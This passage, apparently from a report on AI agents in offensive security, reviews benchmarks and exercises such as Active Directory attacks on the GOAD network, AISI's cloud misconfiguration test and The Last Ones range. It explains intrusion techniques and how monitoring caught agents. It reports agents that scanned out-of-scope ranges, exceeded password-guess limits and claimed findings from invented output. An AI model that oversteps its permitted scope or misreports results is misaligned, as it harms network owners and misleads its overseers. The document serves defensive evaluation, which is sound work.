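so a success earned +1 and a failure −1. The generated machines never contained the benchmark's own passwords, file names or vulnerable programs. The final model runs on one consumer graphics card, and the two stages of training cost about $121 in computing time, excluding the experiments that led up to them. An attacker with a model like this would not need an AI company's service or have to get past its filters.

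The small model failed only on the Docker machine, in eight of ten runs. The researchers had deliberately kept this type of weakness out of its training. In every failed run, it noticed that it could use Docker, and it usually became root inside a container, but it did not become root on the machine itself. Gemma 4 31B solved the same machine in all ten runs without special training, so the small model may have lacked the relevant knowledge.

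The benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models, except perhaps by speed or cost. Opus 4.7's ten successes on each machine are strong evidence that it is reliable on these 12 machines, but weaker evidence about others. Normann and colleagues could keep the benchmark out of their own training data but not out of Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, so those companies' models may have seen it. Exposure alone probably doesn't explain the best models' success, since Probst and colleagues point out that the benchmark also predates their small models, which did poorly.

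A perfect score also doesn't show that a model has surpassed human testers. The professional in the original study had five minutes per machine, and nobody has repeated the comparison with equal time and tools. Every machine in the benchmark has a weakness, so the scores don't reflect whether an agent would report imaginary flaws on a well-configured machine or keep looking for them indefinitely.

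### What a single weakness leaves out

In the office example, the agent has to realise that the support account is worth taking even though that account cannot read the payroll data. The 12 Linux machines hardly test this, because the useful discovery on each one leads to root without going through another account. An agent can do well by checking a list of common mistakes and recognising which one is present.

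Some of the machines require several actions. On the Docker machine, the agent may have to start a container, use it to change the main system and then log in with its new rights. With the scheduled tasks, it also has to wait for a task to run. But on each machine, all the actions exploit a single weakness, and general knowledge of that weakness is enough to plan them. The agent never has to remember a minor finding until a second one makes it useful, as it usually would when combining weaknesses.

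With DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate of 99.2%, an agent would become administrator on ten such machines in a row 92% of the time, if the attempts were independent. If it does much worse on a network, it is probably struggling with another part of the task, such as choosing which account to target or remembering where a password might work.

Happe and colleagues suggested adding test machines where an agent has to go through several user accounts to reach administrator. Two of them, Happe and Cito, have since tested agents on a Windows network, where an agent may need to go through an account without administrator rights to get further.

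## Taking over a Windows domain from inside the network

Microsoft's Active Directory is the usual target when testers start inside a company network. Over 90% of the 1,000 largest US companies use it, according to *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026). Each domain has at least one *domain controller*, a server that stores the list of accounts and checks logins. An intruder who controls this server can act as anyone in the domain.

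### Why one account leads to another

Active Directory saves people from having a separate password for every system. When a clerk logs in, the domain controller issues *tickets*, temporary proofs of identity that other machines accept without asking for the password again. This is convenient for the clerk, but it also gives an intruder several ways to get from one account to the next:

- A stolen account works on every machine that accepts it, so the intruder can try it all over the network.
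- Windows machines can hold the tickets or password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) of the people using them. Other machines may accept these in place of a password, so an administrator of one laptop can often act as its user.
- Programs such as databases run under *service accounts*, which may have broad rights and old passwords. Any user can request a ticket for a service, and if the service account's password is weak, the ticket can be enough to work it out.
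- Some accounts have rights over others, such as resetting their passwords or adding members to a group.
- Domains can trust one another, so an account in one may have rights in the next.

Each of these techniques is a rule on a permission graph that turns one privilege into another. Dos Santos writes that getting from an ordinary account to control of a whole forest, or group of domains, typically takes three to seven such techniques in a row. The agent has to keep track of all the credentials, permissions and tickets it collects.

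### A practice network and a place on it

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, was the first to test a fully autonomous agent on a network of this kind. It used the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately insecure practice network that the security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains and anyone can download. GOAD has five Windows servers. Three are domain controllers, each for a separate domain, and the other two host websites and databases. Scripts imitate staff by connecting to other machines every few minutes, because some attacks work only while people are using the network.

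Happe and Cito's agent started with full control of a Kali Linux machine on the network but no account in any of the domains. The closest starting position that TrustedSec offers its customers is the device that an intruder has plugged into the network. The agent also had a list of possible usernames, like one an attacker might compile from public sources, and a large file of common passwords.

The researchers told the model that it was a professional penetration tester and that it should take over as many accounts and computers as it could, and ultimately the domain administrator's account. It had to stay within a range of network addresses, leave certain machines alone and avoid locking accounts with too many wrong guesses. The researchers also gave it tips on using some of the tools after seeing it repeat the same errors. None of the models they tested refused the task on ethical grounds.

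### One model to plan and another to act

Happe and Cito's own scaffold, cochise, divides the work between a *planner* and an *executor*. The planner keeps a written tree of tasks and findings. It chooses a task, adds details to help the executor, and passes it on. The executor has up to ten rounds to carry out the task by running commands on the Kali machine. It returns a summary and the full output, and the planner updates the tree.

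The scaffold clears the executor's memory after each task, so the executor has access to earlier discoveries only if the planner repeats them. This keeps the executor's instructions short and lets the researchers resume an old run from the saved tree.

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a replication report with the same title as the study, lists five model set-ups. Four use a single model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3, which is small enough to run locally. The fifth uses OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan.

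When the researchers let GPT-4o update the plan in early trials of the pair, the agent could no longer complete attacks with several steps. GPT-4o could apparently carry out the individual steps if o1 decided what each new finding made possible. These trials were informal, but they give more direct evidence about combining weaknesses than the single-machine benchmark could.

Each of the five set-ups had six runs of up to two hours. The researchers chose six by repeating each set-up until two runs in a row produced no new account or lead, then taking the largest number of runs that any set-up had needed. Even so, if the agent finds a path only one time in ten, it would more often than not miss that path in all six runs.

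### What six runs achieved

The table shows the six runs with o1 as planner. An account counts as taken over only if the agent obtained its password or successfully used its hash or ticket. A lead is a concrete opportunity that the agent noted but had not exploited by the end of the run.

| Run | Planning rounds | Accounts taken over | Leads left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3 | 6 | $18 |
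| 2 | 25 | 2 | 5 | $9 |
| 3 | 48 | 3 | 8 | $26 |
| 4 | 61 | 1 | 8 | $36 |
| 5 | 38 | 1 | 6 | $17 |
| 6 | 66 | 1 | 6 | $33 |

Each of the six runs took over at least one account, and together they took over five of the network's 33 accounts. The two runs with the most planning rounds also cost the most, and each took over only one account. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but extra planning did not guarantee further access.

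Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per account taken over, which is the average of the six runs' costs per account. Dividing the total cost of about $139 by all 11 takeovers gives about $13. But several runs took over the same accounts, and a customer would be unlikely to pay twice for the same discovery. Counting each of the five different accounts once gives about $28 per account.

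All three figures look low compared with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing companies typically charge. The agent cost less than $12 an hour, and 94% of that went on the planner. But the researchers did not give a human tester the same task, so this compares only prices, not results. A customer would also have to pay someone to supervise the agent and follow up the leads.

The cheaper models achieved less. According to the project's own notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about $2 an hour, did worse than the o1 pair, and DeepSeek-V3, at about $0.10 an hour, took over few accounts.

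### Leads, dead ends and lost information

The agent usually began by scanning the network, then looked for a first account by guessing passwords, requesting tickets and reading folders open to guests. Once it had an account, it listed the domain's users and groups and looked for its next target. Professional testers sorted its tasks using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The most common techniques were guessing or cracking passwords (62 tasks) and searching shared folders (43).

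Three files in the shared folders contained clues to passwords, and the planner picked out all three. The first was a script with a username and password in plain text. The agent recognised them whenever it read the script. The second contained a password that Windows had encrypted. The agent wrote programs to decrypt it on Linux, but they did not work. The third was a friendly message from one user to another that mentioned a word worth trying as a password. The agent noticed both users' names but did not connect them to accounts on the network, and it never added the word to its list of guesses.

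Conventional scanners do not read documents for meaning, so even the agent's success with the first file went beyond what they can do. The message was harder because nothing in it looked like a credential. To use it, the agent had to combine the word with the usernames it already knew.

Every run also had at least one long dead end, in which the planner assigned essentially the same task more than five times in a row. Typical sticking points were the encrypted password, a service account with a strong password, and a database server. Any of these could have led further, so persisting was not clearly a mistake, but it took up much of the two hours while an average of 6.5 other leads remained open. Happe and Cito suggest a rule that forces the planner to change direction after a fixed number of attempts.

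Other failures came from the division of labour. In one case, the executor captured a password hash and reported it to the planner, which recorded it. The planner then told the executor to crack the hash but didn't include it in the instructions, so the executor searched the Kali machine for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash again. A database of findings that both could read, such as the one in dos Santos's ChainGraph, would address this problem.

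About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid, often because an option was missing or a name was in the wrong format. The executor corrected many of them after reading the error message, but it lost each correction when its memory was cleared and had to relearn it in a later task. Some tools also reported a rejected password as a network failure, so the agent investigated the wrong problem.

The professional testers also recorded attacks that would have worked with a small change, which Happe and Cito call "almost-there" attacks. For example, one agent aimed a suitable attack at the right server but gave the wrong domain name. Another listed accounts whose descriptions contained their passwords but didn't notice the passwords. A somewhat better model might avoid both mistakes, so the number of accounts taken over could rise quickly with modest improvements. In another case, an agent prepared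 a targeted phishing campaign, which could not succeed because the test network had no outgoing mail server and no real people to answer. Its failure is therefore little evidence of whether the messages would have fooled anyone.

### What other researchers can reproduce

The replication report is a guide to repeating the study. The same two researchers wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation. Others can still check much of the work, because the researchers have published the scaffold, the instructions to the models, a ready-made Kali machine, the logs of the runs and the scripts that turn the logs into tables. Anyone can recalculate the costs and numbers of rounds from the logs without building the network, or replay a run to see which leads the agent ignored.

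The number of accounts taken over depends partly on expert judgement, but the testers could check it by trying a claimed password on the network. Happe and Cito also compared the results with GOAD's configuration file. Another researcher can confirm that an attack path works, but cannot calculate the share of all paths that the agent found (its recall). No complete list of GOAD's attack paths exists, because its makers keep adding weaknesses.

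New runs need a computer with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Installing the network takes two to three hours, and the researchers recommend rebuilding it after every run because the agent's attacks can damage it. They can't distribute finished copies of the Windows machines because Microsoft's trial licences expire after 180 days. They had to leave out one database program that Microsoft no longer offered.

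A new run would not follow the same steps, even on an identical network. The researchers set most of the models to vary their answers as little as possible, but this wasn't possible with o1. A fair replication would therefore compare how often agents take over accounts across many runs.

### Later results on GOAD

*LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a blog post Happe wrote for Netidee, the programme that funds his research, describes a newer version of cochise that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. By April 2026, it reports, the agent reliably gained control of one or two of GOAD's three domains for less than two euros. This is a large advance on the earlier result of one to three accounts for $23, but the post doesn't give the number of runs. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

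Dos Santos tested nine newer models on GOAD in October 2026, using a scaffold called NeuroSploit that appears to be his own. It contains 22 sets of instructions for particular Active Directory techniques and seven playbooks for combining them. Each model had three runs of up to eight hours, and dos Santos reports the median result. With the scaffold, every model gained control of all three domains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the fastest at 118 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the slowest at 182 minutes. The cost per run ranged from about $72 to $125.

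He also ran three of the models without the scaffold, giving them the same account and tools, a description of the network and a general instruction to test it. The table shows how many of 14 kinds of technique each model demonstrated.

| Model | With NeuroSploit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 21.4% |

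Dos Santos concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model, but the scaffold's instructions cover the same techniques that the benchmark scores. For example, only models with the scaffold had written guidance on abusing trust between forests, and the others had to think of this themselves. The other measure, completion of multi-stage attacks, uses NeuroSploit's own seven playbooks. Without the scaffold, Opus 4.8 completed only 25% of the stages in these playbooks, which it had not been shown. The results therefore show that current models can carry out known attack paths very reliably, but they are much weaker evidence that the models can find such paths.

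Using many techniques is also different from gaining more access. In the office example, an agent that found only one of the two paths would still have the payroll data. A model that has already taken over a domain has little reason to try four other ways of doing it, unless its instructions say that each one counts.

Without the scaffold, the share of techniques that Claude Opus covered rose from 21% to 54% over three versions. Dos Santos did not test GPT-6 Astra or the other five models without the scaffold, so his results can't show whether the strongest of them still need so much help.

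The benchmark's exact percentages need an independent check because some details seem inconsistent. The 96.4% for Opus 4.6 is 13.5 out of 14, which implies half a point for a technique that a model starts but does not finish. Opus 4.8 without the scaffold finished seven techniques and started three more, so it should have 8.5 points, or 61%, instead of 54%. Dos Santos also places the starting account in one domain, while the agent in Happe and Cito's logs found an account with the same name in another. They used different versions of GOAD, which might explain this, or Dos Santos may have confused the labels. The gap between the two columns is too large for such errors to explain.

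NeuroSploit's checks on what the models claim may be more generally useful than its playbooks. The scaffold assigns each claim a probability and blocks it while the uncertainty is too high. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no claim with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a model's output claims that it has cracked a password, the scaffold makes the model log in with that password before it can build on the claim. A different model also reviews each finding. With these checks, 90% to 100% of reported findings were correct. Without the scaffold, the models made seven to nine false claims per run, and 38% of these were based on output the model had invented.

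The scaffold also restrained the models. Without it, Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit on wrong password guesses four times, tried to copy every password hash in a domain and scanned three address ranges outside the permitted area. On a company network, those guesses would have locked people out of their accounts, which might well have alerted someone.

A different toolkit, Incalmo, which translates a model's general intentions into specific commands, had an even larger effect on other test networks. Models with Incalmo fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four more, whereas without it they failed almost completely. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic both built and tested Incalmo, so every comparison here comes from people testing their own tool, who naturally spent more effort on it than on the alternative. But models also had trouble with command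 formats in Happe and Cito's logs, so part of the benefit is plausibly real.

### What the first account is worth

Dos Santos's agents started with an ordinary domain account, whereas Happe and Cito's agent had to obtain one. Three of Happe and Cito's six runs with o1 ended with a single account, which is roughly what dos Santos's agents had at the start. Comparing the domains dos Santos's agents took over with the accounts Happe and Cito's agent obtained would therefore exaggerate how much the models have improved.

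An agent that starts with an account doesn't have to find a first credential. It can also draw a permission graph almost immediately, because an ordinary user can normally read much of the directory, including who belongs to which group. In one of dos Santos's runs, the graph showed a service account with control over the administrators' group. The agent worked out that account's weak password, added the account to the group and gained control of the domain, all in about 12 minutes. Happe and Cito's agent rarely collected data for such a graph. When it did, it couldn't use the usual graphical viewer and had to extract the information from the raw files.

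An even stronger foothold would be a machine that the attacker already controls and where a domain administrator is logged in. The agent would not need to work out which account to take or how to get near it, but it would still have to recognise the opportunity, obtain the administrator's credential and use it on the domain controller. Success would be good evidence that the agent can move from one machine to another, but little evidence that it could have found the administrator from an ordinary account.

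### Whether the models already knew the network

Like the public puzzles, GOAD has published solutions that a model may have read during training. Happe and Cito checked their logs for shortcuts that could suggest this, such as a model logging in with a well-known GOAD password it had not yet discovered. They found none.

This makes it unlikely that the models were reciting passwords from memory, but memory could help in less obvious ways. A model that has read a guide might know which weakness to try first and then carry out every step properly, and its log would look just like that of a skilled tester with good instincts.

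The accounts on GOAD are also easy to recognise because they are named after *Game of Thrones* characters. The agent noticed this and guessed passwords to match, such as a character's titles and sayings. Happe and Cito consider this a valuable ability, and human testers told them the same. It resembles trying a company's name followed by a postcode as a password. But company usernames rarely come from a television series that has been discussed at length online, so this kind of guessing was probably easier on GOAD than it would be elsewhere.

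Contamination is a greater concern for the 2026 results. The newer models could have learned from more material about GOAD, including Happe and Cito's logs, which record successful attacks in detail. Publishing the logs was the right choice for replication, but may have made the network less useful for testing later models. In dos Santos's runs without the scaffold, the instructions described the network's layout and called it GOAD, so a model did not have to recognise it.

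The scaffold can also give a model solutions to the test. NeuroSploit's playbooks cover attacks that GOAD is known to allow, so they would help even a model with no GOAD material in its training data.

Building a second version of the network, with new names and passwords and the weaknesses on different machines, would directly test whether an agent relies on its memory of GOAD. If the agent did about as well on both versions, memory of GOAD's details would probably explain little of its success. The comparison would work best if the second version left out some weaknesses, because an agent following a remembered solution would keep looking for them.

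## Crossing permission boundaries on a working cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise on the institute's own research platform, which provides its researchers with machines, data and computing power. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for *misconfigurations*, settings that allow more than their owners intended. Nobody had yet found the platform's weaknesses, so the models could not have read the solution beforehand.

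### The target and the assumed attacker

The platform runs on Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers and storage over the internet. Many researchers share it, and permissions determine which machines, files and credentials each can use. A permission boundary is any point where these permissions should stop a user from going further.

The teams attacked a *staging* copy, a separate version of the platform used for testing. It contained no real data, and the attacks could not disrupt anyone's work. Its defences exactly matched those of the live platform, and AISI says the findings applied equally to both.

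The agent played an attacker who had an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine. It had to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or obtain credentials. A dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen login could have the same access. Since researchers use such platforms to run untrusted code, an AI agent that has escaped its isolated test environment might also be in a similar position.

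### Three ways of looking for weaknesses

The teams tried three methods. In the first, they gave a commercial coding agent the private source code and asked it to act as a security reviewer. It read the code without attacking anything.

In the second test, an autonomous agent started with a researcher's access to the staging copy and tried to get information that a researcher should not be able to read. The teams built it with Inspect, a toolkit that AISI released in 2024 for running repeatable tests on models and scoring the results.

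In the third, a security researcher directed a coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher followed up the most promising leads by hand while the model kept looking for others.

| | Reading source code | Autonomous agent | Human directing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to set up | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Main findings | Most reports rated "high" or "critical" | The five-step chain | The five-step chain |
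| False alarms | Most | Fewer | Fewer |
| Total human time | Most | Less | Less |

Reading the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time overall. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported problems were less serious than the model claimed, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design compromises. In other cases, another part of the code already prevented the problem, and the model had not checked.

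AISI doesn't say how many hours checking the reports took, but it could have cost more than the tokens for the entire project, which came to less than £1,000. For example, if an engineer cost £60 an hour and needed half an hour for each report, checking 40 reports would cost £1,200.

An agent that attacks the system can test its own claims. A model that only reads the code has to work out how the parts will behave together, so it is more likely to report paths that fail in practice. However, the code-reading model can examine parts of the system that an agent starting from one account might never reach.

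The teams sometimes had a second model check and filter the reports before engineers looked at them. AISI does not say how many false alarms this removed, or whether it also removed any real flaws.

### A chain of five steps

The most important finding was a misconfiguration in how the platform separated its users. By chaining five steps, an ordinary researcher could gain extra privileges, move laterally and reach other users' work and data, without those users clicking on anything or making a mistake. Both the autonomous agent and the human-directed model found the flaw, which AISI has since fixed.

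AISI calls the five steps "independent", which seems to mean that they used separate techniques. Its engineers could understand the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A reviewer who checks 100 settings one at a time could easily miss such a path, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five of them. An agent does not have to consider all these combinations because it can concentrate on what its current privileges allow.

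Two methods found the same flaw, which is encouraging, but they may not have found it independently. The same group ran both during the same two weeks, and AISI does not say whether a lead from one helped with the other.

One model found the chain for under £150 in tokens. This figure leaves out the staff time needed to prepare the test, and it may also leave out failed attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

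c / p.

For example, if each attempt cost £150 and 20% succeeded, finding the chain would cost £750 on average. At close to £150 per attempt, the project's total token budget would have covered only six attempts, too few to measure a success rate accurately.

AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing and that the most capable ones chained several flaws together. It does not name the models or give success rates or the number of runs or findings, so it is unclear whether most of the models could have found the five-step chain or only the best model could. AISI thinks larger token budgets might have led to more findings.

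### What the monitoring noticed

The monitoring on the staging copy provides useful evidence about whether anyone would notice an agent at work, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on the machines, detected some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour. It flagged unexpected traffic from the staging environment and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

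AISI does not say when these alerts appeared or whether any of the five steps triggered one. An early alert could give defenders time to close the account, but an alert after the agent has copied the data would mainly help them investigate. AISI also does not say whether the agents had instructions to avoid attention, or whether staff would have acted on the alerts.

Agents make repeated attempts partly because they keep failing. A more skilled agent might fail less often, so the advanced system's success in this exercise may not carry over to later models. Unusual traffic may also be easier to spot on a staging copy than on the live platform, where many researchers are working.

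### Real flaws, but no list of them

AISI's engineers had created these flaws by accident, so finding them is better evidence of what an agent could do to a real system than finding weaknesses planted for a test. On the research platform, the agent could not assume that there was a way through, as it could on a practice network, and it had to distinguish real openings from working controls.

As with GOAD, no complete list of attack paths exists, so AISI could not calculate the models' recall. If an agent had found nothing, the platform might have been secure or the agent might have been weak. The models' precision could be calculated from the engineers' checks, but AISI does not publish the counts.

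Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of the total, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose an autonomous agent finds ten flaws, a human-directed model finds eight, and four flaws are on both lists. The agent found half of the human-directed model's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total:

total ≈ (10 × 8) / 4 = 20.

The two lists contain 14 different flaws, so about six remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

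### A search of the government's public code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) describes a larger search for weaknesses. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For a month, it held weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to scan public source code from nine government organisations, with help from AISI and the NCSC.

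The models had no foothold on a running system, so this was not an assumed-breach test. It was closer to AISI's review of its own source code. The teams could share the code with AI companies after little extra checking because it had already been reviewed before publication.

The teams built their own tools, and the study describes three designs:

- One team passed the code through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the previous agent's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line.
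- Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the results to a model as leads. The model then tried to combine individual findings into attack paths and checked whether they were viable.
- A third team turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude.

Together, the teams reported 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding. These included ways to bypass logins, expose data and run an outsider's code. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. However, they already knew about some of the findings and had other controls to deal with them, so the cost per new, exploitable flaw was more than £32.

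In one case, an outsider could have made a public code project's automated system run code by posting it in a comment. The system had access to credentials that the outsider might have used to take over more of the project. The scan found this way in, and an assumed-breach test could then have measured how much further an attacker could get.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concludes that the choice of model matters less than how people use it, because many good models are about equally able to scan code. AISI's exercise only partly supports this. Every model found something useful, but AISI singled out the most capable ones for chaining flaws together. Good models may therefore differ more in combining flaws than in finding single ones, although neither study gives figures for individual models that could confirm this.

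The government has since extended the work. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two pilots had found and fixed over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. By December, the total was 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories from 18 departments, according to Moise's *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (2026). CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*, which calls the pilot Project Dromos, reports a further £24 million to expand AI-powered defences.

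These totals do not show how many flaws remain. Using a laptop and publicly available Claude models, Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane searched 349 repositories from 33 UK public bodies and found more than 100 serious flaws, according to Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026). He may have searched different code from the government pilots, so his results do not prove that the pilots missed these flaws.

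The worst case involved the Planning Inspectorate, which deals with land use in England. It had accidentally published a credential that would have let an outsider read and change all its shared sites and its employees' private file storage. Infobae reports that the inspectorate's monitoring detected Nesbitt-Smith's activity, and that the inspectorate fixed the problem within 20 minutes of hearing from ControlPlane.

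### Using the same test for defence

Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that frontier models were finding vulnerabilities in government that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* quotes him as saying the models were "democratizing" penetration testing.

A defender has several advantages over an intruder using the same model. The defender can attack a copy of the system, read its private source code, and ask the engineers whether a strange setting is deliberate. An agent working for the defender can also set off alarms without being shut out. The defender still has to close every working path, because an intruder needs only one.

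Finding a flaw also doesn't show that a model can exploit it. SecurityWeek carried an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within hours. The official who described the test added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. AISI's autonomous agent provided stronger evidence because it reached data it had no permission to access.

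Defenders also need enough people to check and fix what the models find. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can confirm them. The NCSC advises organisations to decide first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

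AISI plans to repeat its exercise as models improve. Repeating the autonomous agent's test should take less work than repeating the human-directed search, because the teams have already built the test, while the search needs a security researcher's time each time. The same test can also help check repairs. A script that repeats the five steps would show whether the original path is closed, and the agent could look for a way around the fix in new runs.

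## The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a built-in route

Unlike AISI's cloud platform, The Last Ones has an attack path that its designers built in. Every run could succeed, so any failure is due to the agent, and testers can measure how far along the path the agent got.

### The network and its route

The range has about 20 machines spread over four subnets, or sections of a network. The agent's goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. It starts with access to the network but no credentials, according to The Decoder. Happe and Cito's agent started with similar access.

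The built-in route has 32 steps. The agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how a program functions without its source code. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, or a little under 40 minutes per step on average. This estimate covers only time, so it provides no human success rate to compare with a model's.

The testers told each agent whether it had completed the whole task but gave it no feedback on partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. An agent that finds a password halfway through therefore has to judge for itself whether the password is useful. It can take its time, since nobody is defending the network.

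### Results from April to August 2026

The table shows the main published results with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A run counts as finished if the agent completed all 32 steps.

| Published | Model | Runs finished | Average steps | 95% interval for the finishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–31% |
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7–65% |
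| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | not given | 3–56% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | 7–65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given | 26–88% |
| July–August | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 0.3–45% |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second at the end of April, finishing in two of ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* listed GPT-5.5 as finishing in three of ten, without explaining the change.

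The May post also covered a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first version. It also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, in three of ten runs, which the first version had never done. Comparing results for "Mythos Preview" therefore requires knowing which version the testers used.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

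Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then became the first open-weight model reported to finish the range. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

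By then, four closed models had finished the range, the best two in six and seven out of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI do not name them. The one with seven is probably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because The Decoder reports that it had the best result in July, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

An average of 28.5 out of 32 leaves little room to tell the leading models apart. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, a hardened network with no built-in route.

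### How much ten runs can show

The intervals in the table are wide because ten runs are not many. Each interval contains the true finishing rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three finished runs out of ten, its ends L and U are the rates that satisfy

P(3 or more finished, if the true rate is L) = 2.5%

P(3 or fewer finished, if the true rate is U) = 2.5%

This gives L = 6.7% and U = 65.2%. For six out of ten, the interval runs from 26.2% to 87.8%. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

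The two intervals overlap a lot, so the later version of Mythos Preview may have improved less than its doubled score suggests. The two versions finished nine of their 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three to six would occur by chance 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence that the later version was stronger, including its success on Cooling Tower, but the scores on The Last Ones alone do not establish it.

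The results also don't show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the first version of Mythos Preview, because a change of one run could reverse the order. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview is much more convincing. If those two were equally good, there would be only about a 1% chance of a split as uneven as zero to six.

Testers would need more runs, about 40 of each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. AISI puts the cost of a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 80 runs would cost about $6,800. A government institute can afford that, but repeating it for every model and every range would become expensive. AISI has since released optstop, which it says continues an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is already precise.

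In AISI's charts, the shaded band around each model's average shows the range from its worst run to its best. It is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, but extra runs can widen this band and never narrow it, whereas they usually narrow a confidence interval.

### The arithmetic of 32 steps

Suppose an agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ends the run. It then finishes with probability p³². A finishing rate of 30% requires

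p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%,

and a rate of 60% requires about 98.4%. In other words, an agent can double its finishing rate by cutting its failures from 3.7 to 1.6 per hundred steps. An improvement that would be hard to notice on a short puzzle can therefore have a dramatic effect on a long attack.

The same assumptions predict how far the agent gets on average. It completes at least k steps with probability pᵏ, so the average is

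p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

With p = 96.3%, the formula gives an average of about 18 steps, but the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three finished runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged nearly 18, compared with only about 12 under the formula for runs that fail.

One such gap could be due to chance, because an average over ten runs can easily be off by four steps. But the other models differ from the formula in the same direction. The table shows the finishing rate that each model's average would imply if all the steps were equally hard.

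| Model | Average steps | Implied finishing rate | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Based on the averages, about nine of these 30 runs should have finished, but only four did. The runs that failed also got further than expected, so some of the later steps are probably much harder than the early ones.

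An extreme example fits Mythos Preview's result almost perfectly. Suppose the agent always completes every step except the nineteenth, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Three runs in ten would then reach step 32 and the rest would stop after step 18, for an average of

0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18 = 22.2 steps.

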